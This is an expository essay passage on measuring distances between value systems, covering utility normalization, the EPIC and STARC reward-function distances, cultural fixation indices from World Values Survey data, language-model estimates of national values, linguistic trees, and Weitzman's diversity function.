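A utility function can represent strength of preference by giving each outcome a number. Here, an outcome is a world devoted to one of the four goods. The numbers describe preferences between gambles. If someone's preferences satisfy a set of consistency conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Someone with utilities of 10 for welfare, 9 for knowledge, 1 for beauty and 0 for growth would be indifferent between knowledge for certain and a 90 per cent chance of welfare with a 10 per cent chance of growth.

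But preferences don't determine the function uniquely. Any function of the form

$$u'(x) = a\,u(x) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

ranks every gamble in the same way. The scale a and the zero point b are as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying the utilities above by 100 gives 1,000, 900, 100 and 0, which differ from the originals by 990 for welfare alone, although they describe the same value system. Dividing by 1,000 instead gives 0.010, 0.009, 0.001 and 0. Reversing these numbers produces someone with the opposite preferences, but no utility changes by more than 0.010. A raw difference between utility functions can therefore be huge when two people agree about everything and tiny when they agree about nothing.

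This is an old difficulty in economics. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone can't show that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true faces the same problem, because weighing the theories against one another requires knowing how a large wrong according to one compares with a large wrong according to another.

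### Range or variance

A normalization rule puts utility functions on a common scale by making some statistic equal for all of them. Range normalization equalizes the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. Variance normalization equalizes the variance, the average squared difference from the mean, so it takes every outcome into account.

The choice of rule can reverse which value systems are further apart. Consider four of them, with some ties to keep the arithmetic simple:

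| Value system | w | k | b | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

P and Q each divide the outcomes into good and bad, and disagree about whether knowledge or beauty is good. X and Y each have one best and one worst outcome, and X's best is Y's worst. All four have a mean of 5, so their zero points already match. One way to measure distance is to square the differences in utility, add them up and take the square root, which gives 14.1 between P and Q and 12.2 between X and Y. All four have a range of 10, but the standard deviation is 5 for P and Q and 3.54 for X and Y.

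| Pair | Distance after dividing by the range | Distance after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| X and Y | 1.22 | 3.46 |

With range normalization, P and Q are further apart. With variance normalization, X and Y are.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance. They want theories to have equal influence on a person's decisions when that person has equal confidence in them, and they argue that range normalization gives too much influence to theories shaped like P and Q. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism for which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalization treats each theory's worst option as equally bad, so the lie counts as heavily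 as ten billion lives of agony. It therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001 per cent.

Their argument is about influence, and a diversity measure doesn't give anyone influence, but part of the argument is still a reason to prefer variance normalization here. Under range normalization, the utilities of P and Q spread further from the mean than those of X and Y, which tends to put value systems like P and Q further from everything else. A planner who relied on those distances would give extra protection to doctrines that divide the world into good and bad, just because of the shape of their utility functions.

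However, both kinds of normalization magnify faint preferences, because they divide them by a small range or standard deviation. A people that hardly cares which of the four worlds it gets will then look as committed as a people of zealots. If strength of commitment is part of what makes value systems different, normalization removes some of the difference the analyst wanted to measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a related objection, that some moral theories may have higher stakes than others.

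### EPIC

Machine learning researchers face the same problem with reward functions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward from following it, discounted by a factor γ per step. Programmers often can't write down the reward function they want, so they have a program infer one from people's behaviour or stated preferences. They then need to know how far the learned function is from the intended one.

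A reward function is like a value system for someone who acts repeatedly, and it has more arbitrary features than a utility function. Its scale is arbitrary, and so is any potential shaping, which changes the rewards without changing which behaviour is best. For example, ignoring discounting, paying a traveller 5 coins for entering a town and charging 5 coins for leaving it doesn't change which route is best, because the payments cancel out over a long journey. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The total effect on a long journey depends only on the starting point.

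*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes both features. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and potential shaping, since such functions have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor.

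The calculation starts by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - M(s) + \gamma\left(M(s') - M_0\right)$$

Here M(s) is the average reward for a random action that leads from s to a random state, and M₀ is the average of M(s) over random states. The analyst chooses the probabilities of the random states and actions. Any shaping bonus cancels because it appears in those averages with the opposite sign, so all shaped versions of a reward function have the same standard version.

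Next, the analyst chooses a coverage distribution, which gives a probability to each possible transition from one state to another, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over those transitions. The distance is

$$D_{EPIC} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The correlation-based distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation doesn't depend on scale because it in effect normalizes variance, so no separate normalization is necessary. For the four value systems above, the formula gives 0.71 for P and Q and 0.87 for X and Y, which are the variance-normalized distances divided by 4.

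EPIC also comes with a guarantee about behaviour. Regret is how much worse one would do, by one's own standards, if someone else's best policy were in force. For value systems, that is roughly how bad a world run by the other side would be. Gleave and colleagues proved that

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{EPIC}(R_A,R_B)$$

where G_A is the return according to R_A, and π_A and π_B are the best policies for the two reward functions. K is large if the coverage distribution gives little probability to transitions that those policies would often make. As the distance approaches zero, so does the regret, but the bound can be very loose. With 100 states, four actions and equal coverage of all transitions, their result only ensures that K is at most 40,000.

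EPIC did better in practice than that bound would suggest. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a maze where a program had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Programs trained on two learned reward functions, at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one, did nearly as well as programs trained on the true reward. Programs trained on two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, did far worse. The same was true in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

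### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argued in *STARC* that EPIC can separate reward functions that should count as the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in each state has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so anyone who maximizes average reward will treat the two reward functions alike. EPIC can still give them a positive distance.

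STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that also removes this difference. Its three steps are to replace each reward function with a standard version c(R), divide by a measure n of that version's size, and apply an ordinary distance m to the results:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

One way to compute the standard version of a reward function is to average each reward over the states an action can lead to, then correct for the total reward expected from each state under some fixed policy. One can then divide the standard version by the difference between the returns of the best and worst policies, which is range normalization applied to policies. If the standard version is zero everywhere, it stays at zero.

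A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This is a formal version of the default that two doctrines count as one value system if they would always lead to the same choices. Skalse and colleagues also proved a guarantee in both directions. If policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ according to R₂, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

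where J₁ is the expected return according to R₁ and U is a constant. A switch that R₂ favours can therefore cost only a limited share of what was at stake according to R₁. There is also a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some switch would be costly. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward function instead of what was at stake. Skalse and colleagues consider this less informative, because a loss that is small next to the reward function could still be nearly everything that a policy could gain or lose.

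In their comparison of 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. Estimates in larger environments can be poor, though. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9, when the true distance was 0. The estimate for exact opposites was 1.7. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, which may be enough for choosing among reward functions, but a diversity measure that added up such distances would count equivalent reward functions as diverse.

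Skalse and colleagues call STARC "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions, because any distance with both guarantees must agree with it up to constant factors. But constant factors matter when measuring diversity, because they can change which pair of value systems is further apart. In a single choice among four outcomes, range and variance normalization both produce STARC distances, which differ by at most a constant factor, yet they disagree about whether P and Q are further apart than X and Y. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of two losses of diversity is worse when the distances are similar.

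### Later work on reward distances

Later work has mostly tried to make both distances usable with limited data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that EPIC needs rewards for most of the possible transitions. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 transitions, but a program that can only move to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. STARC avoids some of EPIC's problems, but it requires estimates of long-run value that can take as much computation as training a program. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to EPIC's standard version to make it less sensitive to missing transitions.

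One of their experiments comes close to what a diversity measure needs. They inferred reward functions from the behaviour of several agents, then used the distances between the functions to identify the agent each came from. Under their distance, functions from the same agent were more similar, and functions from different agents less similar, than under the earlier distances.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents EPIC, STARC and an intermediate method called DARD as the main distances, and recommends them particularly when the true rewards are available for comparison. No distance published in 2026 appears to have replaced them. Civilizations have no true rewards to look up, so every distance between them would be calculated from two estimates.

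### Choices that no one has met

All these distances depend on which situations the analyst includes. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three states A > B > C and a program that has learned A > C > B. While A is available, both choose it, so the program's behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable, the program chooses C, the user's last choice.

A distance that covers more than observed behaviour can still miss such differences. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage that was identical to the true one, except that it gave a larger reward for a place on the far side of the wall. Mirage was 0.00005 from the true reward when they took the coverage distribution from an expert who went straight to the goal, and 0.397 when they mixed the expert's routes with random wandering. A program trained on Mirage did about as badly as one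 trained on the worst of the learned reward functions.

Normalization also depends on irrelevant options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend normalizing over all the options that a person might ever face, since normalizing within each decision can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their approach requires a probability for every possible option. They suggest using the probabilities that the person would assign before seeing any evidence, and accept that this would be hard in practice. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of their collaborators, any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory dictate the result must depend on irrelevant options.

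The problem is severe for agents who will face choices that no one has faced before. Suppose four more goods, which no one has thought of yet, turn out to matter as much as the original four. Eight goods form 28 pairs, and only six of those pairs contain just the original goods. The rankings wkbg and wkgb, now 1 apart, could disagree about all 22 other pairs and end up 23 apart, while the opposite rankings wkbg and gbkw could agree about all 22 and stay 6 apart.

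Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but warn that very broad coverage gives weight to impossible ones, such as teleporting across the maze. For the long-run future, deciding what is plausible means forecasting which choices will arise, and those choices will differ between futures. Three powers competing for territory will face decisions about war that a single ruler never will. If an analyst calculated each future's distances over its own choices, the distances for the two futures would be on different scales.

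Using only the choices that people could actually make would also hide the disagreements of people without power. If nothing anyone does affects the outcome, any reward function that depends only on outcomes gives every policy the same return, so the STARC distance between any two such functions is zero. The subjects of a perfectly locked-in regime would appear to share one value system because none of them could act on their disagreements. To avoid this, the analyst has to ask what they would choose if they had the power, and use the same list of choices for every future. In the running example, that list is the four goods, and all the distances in the tables are calculated on the assumption that no fifth good will ever matter.

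## Estimating distances from surveys, texts and shared ancestry

Nobody has written down a complete ranking of goods for any real people, so distances between real value systems have to come from indirect evidence, mostly questionnaire answers, written texts and family trees. Which peoples appear close can depend on the source used.

### The cultural fixation index

Population geneticists use the fixation index, F<sub>ST</sub>, to measure how far two populations have separated. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, applied it to culture, with survey questions in place of genes and answers in place of gene variants. For one question, the index is

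$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}$$

where H<sub>T</sub> is the probability that two random people from the combined population give different answers, and H<sub>g</sub> is the average probability of this for two people from the same group.

Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of an equally large group say yes to a question. Across both groups, 60 per cent say yes, so H<sub>T</sub> is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Within the groups, the probabilities of disagreement are 0.32 and 0.48, which average 0.40. The index is therefore (0.48 − 0.40)/0.48, or about 0.17, so about a sixth of the disagreement lies between the groups. The index would be 0 if both groups had the same share of yes answers and 1 if everyone in one group said yes and everyone in the other said no. The overall distance between two countries is the average of the index over all questions.

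The accepted manuscript also contains a formula for categorical answers that gives 0.33 here. That formula would give total opposites a value of 2, which contradicts the stated maximum of 1.

Muthukrishna and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people, collected between 2005 and 2014 in 80 countries where about 85 per cent of the world's population lives. Some of the distances are:

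| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Hong Kong | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Qatar | 0.176 | 0.262 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Egypt is the furthest country from the United States, and Qatar is the furthest from China. The average distance between regions of India is 0.11, about the same as the distance between Japan and the United States, while the average between regions of the United States is 0.01. The results don't depend heavily on individual questions. Dropping a random half of them produced distances that correlated with the originals at 0.95 for distances from the United States and 0.87 for distances from China.

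### Squares and averages

The index is less suitable for a diversity function than it looks, because it is based on squared differences. A gap of 40 percentage points (80% against 40%) gives a distance of 0.17, while a gap of 20 points around the same average (70% against 50%) gives 0.04. Halving the gap therefore cuts the distance to about a quarter. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that 0.6 on their scale is not twice as much as 0.3, but Weitzman's function adds distances, which assumes that it is.

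The index also violates the triangle inequality. Sweden is 0.115 from the United States and Colombia is 0.102 from it, so Sweden and Colombia should be at most 0.217 apart, but their distance is 0.261. Taking square roots removes the violation here, since 0.51 is less than 0.34 + 0.32, but it also makes a distant people count for less relative to a near one. Egypt is nine times as far from the United States as Canada is on the original scale, and three times as far after taking roots. A planner choosing between one very distinctive people and several mildly distinctive ones could get opposite answers from the two scales.

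Averaging over separate questions can completely hide differences. Suppose one people is split evenly between the rankings wkbg and gbkw, and another between kbgw and wgbk. For every pair of goods, half of each people prefers one and half the other, so the index is zero on all six questions, even though no member of the first people shares a ranking with any member of the second.

*Machine Learning Culture* proposes an alternative distance that could detect this, the accuracy of a program trained to guess a respondent's country from the answers. A program that saw whole rankings could tell the two split peoples apart every time. But accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, and many slight differences are enough to bring it close to that limit, as in the earlier example with 300 questions. With a long enough questionnaire, most pairs of peoples could therefore be near the maximum distance.

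### Whether national values have diverged

Repeated surveys can also show whether the distances are growing. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions asked in all seven waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each wave.

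The averages spread further apart over time on 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, the spread grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience. These are among the most extreme cases, and the overall trend was modest, with a standardized effect of 0.17 in the analysis by question and 0.05 in a separate analysis of each country's distance from the world median. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, puts the increase across all 40 questions at 28 per cent.

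Values diverged mostly because rich Western countries became more tolerant of individual choices while much of the world changed less or moved the other way. In Australia, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent between the country's first and last surveys. In Pakistan, it rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

The survey has added countries, which could make values appear to diverge. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis for countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves and found similar effects. They also compared the same 33 countries across three decades and found that their values were more distinctive in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, with no significant difference between the two later decades. The evidence that values diverged in the late twentieth century is therefore fairly good,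 but the evidence that they are still diverging is much weaker.

Other studies have found countries moving in a common direction. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (Kaasa and Minkov, 2020) compared 18 countries in the 1990s and 2010s. According to Jackson and Medvedev, it found a general shift towards traits typical of rich, individualist Western countries, though the size of the shift varied between questionnaires. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved towards values of independence between 1960 and 2011. Countries moving in the same direction can still diverge if they move at different speeds. Between about 2000 and 2020, for instance, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap between them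 by half.

Talhelm suggests that wealth lets people act on values they already had, so differences grow as countries become richer. He supports this with census data from China, where rice farming historically required more cooperation than wheat farming. The correlation between a province's history of rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. China has only about thirty provinces, so chance could explain part of the rise. A stronger correlation also doesn't prove that the differences between provinces have grown.

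Even if national averages have spread out, Weitzman's function wouldn't necessarily have risen. Jackson and Medvedev found that values diverged globally but converged within regions, which can raise the average distance while reducing diversity. Take the four-way future, with wkbg, kbgw, bgwk and gwkb. The average distance is 3.3, and Weitzman's function gives 10 above the base value. Suppose the four civilizations regroup into two regions, one with wkbg and wkgb and the other with gbkw and bgkw. The average distance rises to 4, but Weitzman's function falls to 8, because each civilization now has another very close to it. Finding out whether the function has risen or fallen for real countries would require recalculating it from the distances between every pair of countries in each survey wave.

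### Asking language models

Surveys can't reach peoples that no longer exist, and they often miss small or closed societies. Texts sometimes cover these groups, although the writers may be hostile to them. Much of what historians know about the Cathars comes from the records of the inquisitors who prosecuted them.

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, offer a cheap way to extract values from writing. A researcher can ask a model how the people of a country would answer a questionnaire, then calculate distances from its replies. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested whether such replies match survey results. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus for the distribution of answers to ten World Values Survey indicators in 40 countries. Some prompts named only the country, and others also named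 the year of one of its surveys, which took place between about 1999 and 2023. They asked each question ten times and averaged the replies.

They then placed the real and predicted answers on a map with two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. The models generally put countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but several years behind. They were much worse at describing change. They captured only part of the movement that had occurred, showed movement where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals. For 19 of the 40 countries, the surveys themselves were too imprecise to show whether values had moved in a steady direction or turned back.

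A language model might therefore provide a rough table of present distances, but it would be a poor guide to how those distances will change. Even its success with present values is hard to interpret, because survey results and discussions of them are public, and the model may partly be reproducing the survey it is supposed to replace. Success of that kind would be no reason to trust the model's estimates for a people nobody has surveyed.

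Daryani and colleagues review earlier studies which found that language models often express opinions similar to those of people in the United States and other English-speaking or Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to the opinions of people there, but it helps more when the training data contain plenty of text in that country's languages. Errors are therefore likely to be largest for the peoples whose values are hardest to find out by other means.

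Models may also understate the variety of views within a people. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examines a trade-off in language models between alignment with a culture and diversity. A loss of variety within groups would distort the fixation index. If a model left out many dissenters and turned the true shares of 80 and 40 per cent into 90 and 30, the index would rise from 0.17 to 0.38, and the two peoples would seem more than twice as far apart.

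### Distances from a family tree

Weitzman's function is simplest when the distances come from a family tree. If all the living members are equally far from the root and distance is the time since two members' last common ancestor, the distances are ultrametric. Weitzman's function then equals the tree's total branch length, up to a constant. When a member dies out, diversity falls by the length of the branch that it shares with no survivor.

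Languages have family trees too, and thousands of them are endangered. Perrault, Farrell and Davies (2017), in *Tongues on the EDGE*, ranked 350 Austronesian languages, a family that spread from Taiwan across the Pacific, by combining how distinctive each one is with how likely it is to disappear. They used a tree that other researchers had built from 210 basic words in each language. A language's distinctiveness is the length of its own branch plus an equal share of every branch it inherited. If five living languages descend from a branch of length 10, for example, each receives 2 from it. Perrault and colleagues then calculated

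$$\text{score} = \ln(1+D) + \tfrac{1}{4}E\ln 2$$

where D is distinctiveness divided by the average, and E is an endangerment level of up to 4. Each extra level represents a doubling of the probability of extinction.

| Rank | Language | Distinctiveness D | Endangerment E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kavalan | 3.36 | 4 | 2.17 |
| 2 | Tanibili | 2.21 | 4 | 1.86 |
| 3 | Waropen | 2.50 | 3 | 1.77 |
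| 4 | Sengseng | 3.13 | 2 | 1.77 |
| 5 | Magori | 1.88 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 6 | Xârâcùù | 3.66 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 350 | Indonesian | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Kavalan, from Taiwan, had only 24 speakers in 2000. Xârâcùù, from New Caledonia, is the most distinctive of the 350 languages but ranks lower because about 6,000 people speak it and children still learn it. Losing one average indigenous language of Taiwan would reduce measured diversity more than losing all four endangered languages of French Polynesia, because those four have many close relatives.

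Because of the quarter in the formula, four extra levels of endangerment multiply a language's priority by only 2, although they multiply its assumed probability of extinction by 16. Perrault and colleagues reduced the weight of endangerment because it would otherwise have dominated the ranking, but the formula therefore no longer ranks languages by expected loss of diversity. With endangerment at full weight, Magori would move ahead of both Waropen and Sengseng.

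Even for languages, time since separation is a poor measure of difference. Icelandic and Norwegian both descend from Old Norse, which split about a thousand years ago, but the basic vocabulary of Norwegian has changed five times faster. Perrault and colleagues therefore used a tree whose branch lengths represent word replacements instead of years. This describes the languages better, but living languages are no longer equally far from the root, so Weitzman's function no longer exactly matches total branch length.

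### Why descent is a poor guide to values

A tree records how lineages split, but not what one lineage later borrowed from another. Magori, fifth in the ranking, borrowed many words and grammatical structures from Magi, an unrelated neighbour. The calculation ignores borrowing that nobody has identified, so Perrault and colleagues warn that it may overstate how distinctive Magori is. This problem arose even though the calculation used a list of words that linguists had chosen because speakers seldom borrow them. No comparable list exists for values, and a people can adopt a foreign religion while keeping its own language.

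Peoples can also develop similar values without borrowing them. Jackson and Medvedev found that similarity in wealth was the strongest correlate of similarity in values, with a standardized effect of 0.59 in the latest wave. The standardized effect for geographical proximity rose from 0.16 to 0.35 over time. Neither result establishes a cause, but both are hard to represent on a tree, where separated lineages can't rejoin.

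Genetic and linguistic distances have been poor substitutes for cultural distance. In the data of Muthukrishna and colleagues, the correlation between genetic and cultural distance was only about 0.2 for distances from the United States and just under 0.4 for distances from China. The correlation between linguistic and cultural distance from the United States was 0.14 or −0.17, depending on how linguistic distance was measured. Hong Kong is genetically more than ten times closer to China than to Great Britain, but after a century of British rule it is culturally similar to both.

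An error of this kind could lead a planner to lose much of the diversity that could have been saved. Suppose one people splits in two, and a thousand years later one branch holds the ranking wkbg and the other holds gbkw. Meanwhile, an unrelated people has also come to hold wkbg. A planner who can save only two of the three and relies on the tree will save the unrelated people and either of the relatives. If the planner chooses the relative that holds wkbg, the two peoples saved have the same ranking, and Weitzman's function gives only the base value. Saving the two relatives would have given 6 more.

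### Questions that don't travel

Direct evidence about values avoids this error, but only if people in different cultures understand the questions in the same way. Two peoples might both say that religion is very important, one because it guides private prayer and the other because it determines criminal law, and their distance on that question would be zero. Response habits can also create false distances, because people in some cultures are more willing to choose the ends of a scale. Muthukrishna and colleagues reduced this problem by combining adjacent answers, such as "very important" and "rather important". But they could then no longer distinguish a people that cares intensely from one that cares moderately, which is often a real difference in values.

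Surveys do not ask every question in every society, and Daryani and colleagues found that missing answers were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. A distance calculated from the remaining questions may omit the topics on which those societies differ most from others.

The range of the questionnaire is a deeper problem for comparing long-run futures. All the distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues report from the United States and China are below 0.3, on a scale that goes up to 1. These distances measure how far apart present countries are on questions that researchers chose because people today disagree about them. They don't limit how far future values could move, and many of the questions would make no sense to agents without children, marriages or neighbours. If every society today ranked growth last, researchers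 would have little reason to ask about it, and the survey would miss how a successor that ranked growth first differed from them.

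## Weitzman's function, computed step by step

We still have to turn the table of distances into one number for each set. For a pair, the diversity can be the distance between the two members, but with three or more members we need a rule for which distances to add. Adding all of them counts the same difference more than once. If a power that holds wkgb joined the two blocs that hold wkbg and gbkw, the sum would double from 6 to 12, even though wkgb is nearly the same as wkbg.

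### The recursion

Weitzman defines the distance from an item j to a set Q as the distance to its nearest member:

$$d(j,Q) = \min_{i \in Q} d(j,i)$$

In the four-way future, for example, gwkb is 3 from wkbg, 4 from kbgw and 3 from bgwk, so its distance to the set of those three is 3. The diversity V of a set S is then

$$V(S) = \max_{i \in S}\left\{V(S\setminus i) + d(i,\,S\setminus i)\right\}, \qquad V(\{i\}) = d_0$$

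where S \ i is the set without member i. To find V, remove each member in turn and add its distance from the remaining set to the diversity of that set. The largest total is V(S). The diversity of each remaining set comes from the same formula, until only one member is left and V is the base value d0.

The locked-in future has a single member, so its diversity is d0. For a pair, the formula gives d0 plus the distance. In the competitive future, {gwkb, gkwb} and {gwkb, gwbk} therefore have a diversity of d0 + 1, and {gkwb, gwbk} has d0 + 2. For all three powers, there are three totals to compare:

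| Member removed | Distance to the other two | Diversity of the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gwkb | 1 | d0 + 2 | d0 + 3 |
| gkwb | 1 | d0 + 1 | d0 + 2 |
| gwbk | 1 | d0 + 1 | d0 + 2 |

The diversity of the competitive future is d0 + 3. For any set of three, V is d0 plus the largest and smallest pairwise distances.

The two-bloc future has a diversity of d0 + 6. In the four-way future, the distances among any three civilizations are 3, 3 and 4, so those three have a diversity of d0 + 7. The fourth is always 3 from its nearest neighbour, which brings the total to d0 + 10.

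Other distances between rankings change the numbers but not the order of the futures, except for one tie:

| Future (diversity above d0) | Kendall | Footrule | Top-weighted | Top good only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Two-bloc | 6 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Four-way | 10 | 20 | 20 | 3 |

The base value, d0, doesn't affect the order of the futures or the differences between them, but it does affect the ratios. The two-bloc future has twice the diversity of the competitive one if d0 is 0, but only about 3 per cent more if d0 is 100. For the cranes, Weitzman set d0 to their genetic distance from the limpkin, their nearest relative outside the family. Value systems have no obvious equivalent, so a claim that one future preserves "half the diversity" of another means little without a justification for the chosen d0.

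### Why the formula takes the largest total

A loss should reduce diversity more when no close relative survives, but the reduction can't always equal the lost member's distance from its nearest surviving neighbour. If it did, then in the table for the competitive future, the loss of gwkb would imply that the full set has a diversity of d0 + 3, while the loss of either other power would imply d0 + 2.

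Taking the largest total ensures that removing any member reduces diversity by at least the distance to its nearest remaining member. Every set has at least one member, which Weitzman calls a link species, whose removal reduces diversity by exactly that distance.

Weitzman's function is also the smallest function that meets this requirement. Suppose another function W equals d0 for single members and falls by at least the distance to the nearest remaining member whenever a member is lost. Then W is at least as large as V for every pair. For a set of three, each total in the recursion for V is therefore no greater than W, so W is again at least as large as V. The same argument extends to sets of any size.

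There is an equivalent way to calculate V. List the members in some order and add up each one's distance to the nearest member before it. The largest sum that any order can produce is V minus d0. Several useful properties follow:

- A duplicate adds nothing. Whichever copy comes later in the list contributes zero, and its presence doesn't change any other member's nearest distance.
- A member that differs from all the others always adds something.
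- V never falls when some distances increase and the rest stay the same.
- Small errors in the distances have limited effects. If each distance is wrong by at most e, the diversity of n members is wrong by at most (n − 1)e.

The last property matters when distances are estimated from surveys or texts. An error of 0.5 in each distance could change the four-way future's score by up to 1.5 and the two-bloc future's by up to 0.5, which is not enough to put the four-way future below the two-bloc future.

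### When the distances form a tree

The order of the list makes no difference when the distances are ultrametric, which means that the two largest distances among any three members are equal. For example, wkbg and kbwg are 2 apart, and both are 4 from bgwk. The total is 2 + 4 = 6 if the list starts with wkbg and kbwg, and 4 + 2 = 6 if it starts with bgwk and either of the others.

On a family tree with these distances, wkbg and kbwg split 2 units of time ago, and their common ancestor split from the ancestor of bgwk 4 units ago. The tree has these branches:

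| Branch | Length |
|---|---|
| wkbg alone | 2 |
| kbwg alone | 2 |
| Shared by wkbg and kbwg | 2 |
| bgwk alone | 4 |
| Stem from the first split back to d0 | d0 − 4 |

The lengths add up to d0 + 6, which equals V. Weitzman asks for a large d0 because the stem's length would be negative if d0 were below 4.

Losing either wkbg or kbwg alone reduces diversity by 2. Losing both reduces it by 6 instead of 4, because the branch they shared then has no surviving descendants.

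Nehring and Puppe explain that Weitzman noticed that the total can depend on the order in which members are added, and showed that this problem disappears only for ultrametric distances. With three members, an order that starts with the most distant pair gives the largest distance plus the smallest, and any other order gives the middle distance plus the smallest. These sums are equal only if the largest and middle distances are equal, as they must be in an ultrametric.

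Even for other distances, the recursion produces a tree whose total branch length is V. Weitzman interprets this tree as the most likely evolutionary tree in a statistical sense. But the length of a member's branch is then only a very rough guide to how much diversity would be lost with it. For value systems, such a tree would be a classification, not a history of descent.

### Contributions that rise as the set grows

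The distances in the competitive future are 1, 1 and 2, so they are not ultrametric. If the list starts with gkwb and gwbk, in either order, the sum is 2 + 1 = 3. The other four orders give 1 + 1 = 2. The recursion uses the larger sum, 3.

As a result, gwbk adds more diversity to the more diverse of two worlds, which is odd because its nearest neighbour in both is gwkb, at a distance of 1. Adding gwbk to a world that contains only gwkb raises diversity by 1, from d0 to d0 + 1. If gkwb is already there too, adding gwbk raises diversity by 2, from d0 + 1 to d0 + 3.

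Nehring and Puppe call this property counterintuitive. In their view, the diversity an item adds to a set should not increase as the set grows, a condition called submodularity. With ultrametric distances, Weitzman's function always meets this condition, because an item's contribution is its distance to the nearest member of the set, and adding members cannot increase that distance.

The effect can inflate the score of many similar powers. Suppose the competitive future contained all six rankings that put growth first. Its diversity would be d0 + 7, because gwkb and gbkw are 3 apart and each of the other four rankings adds 1. The two-bloc future scores less, d0 + 6, even though its blocs disagree about all six pairs of goods and the six powers disagree about only three.

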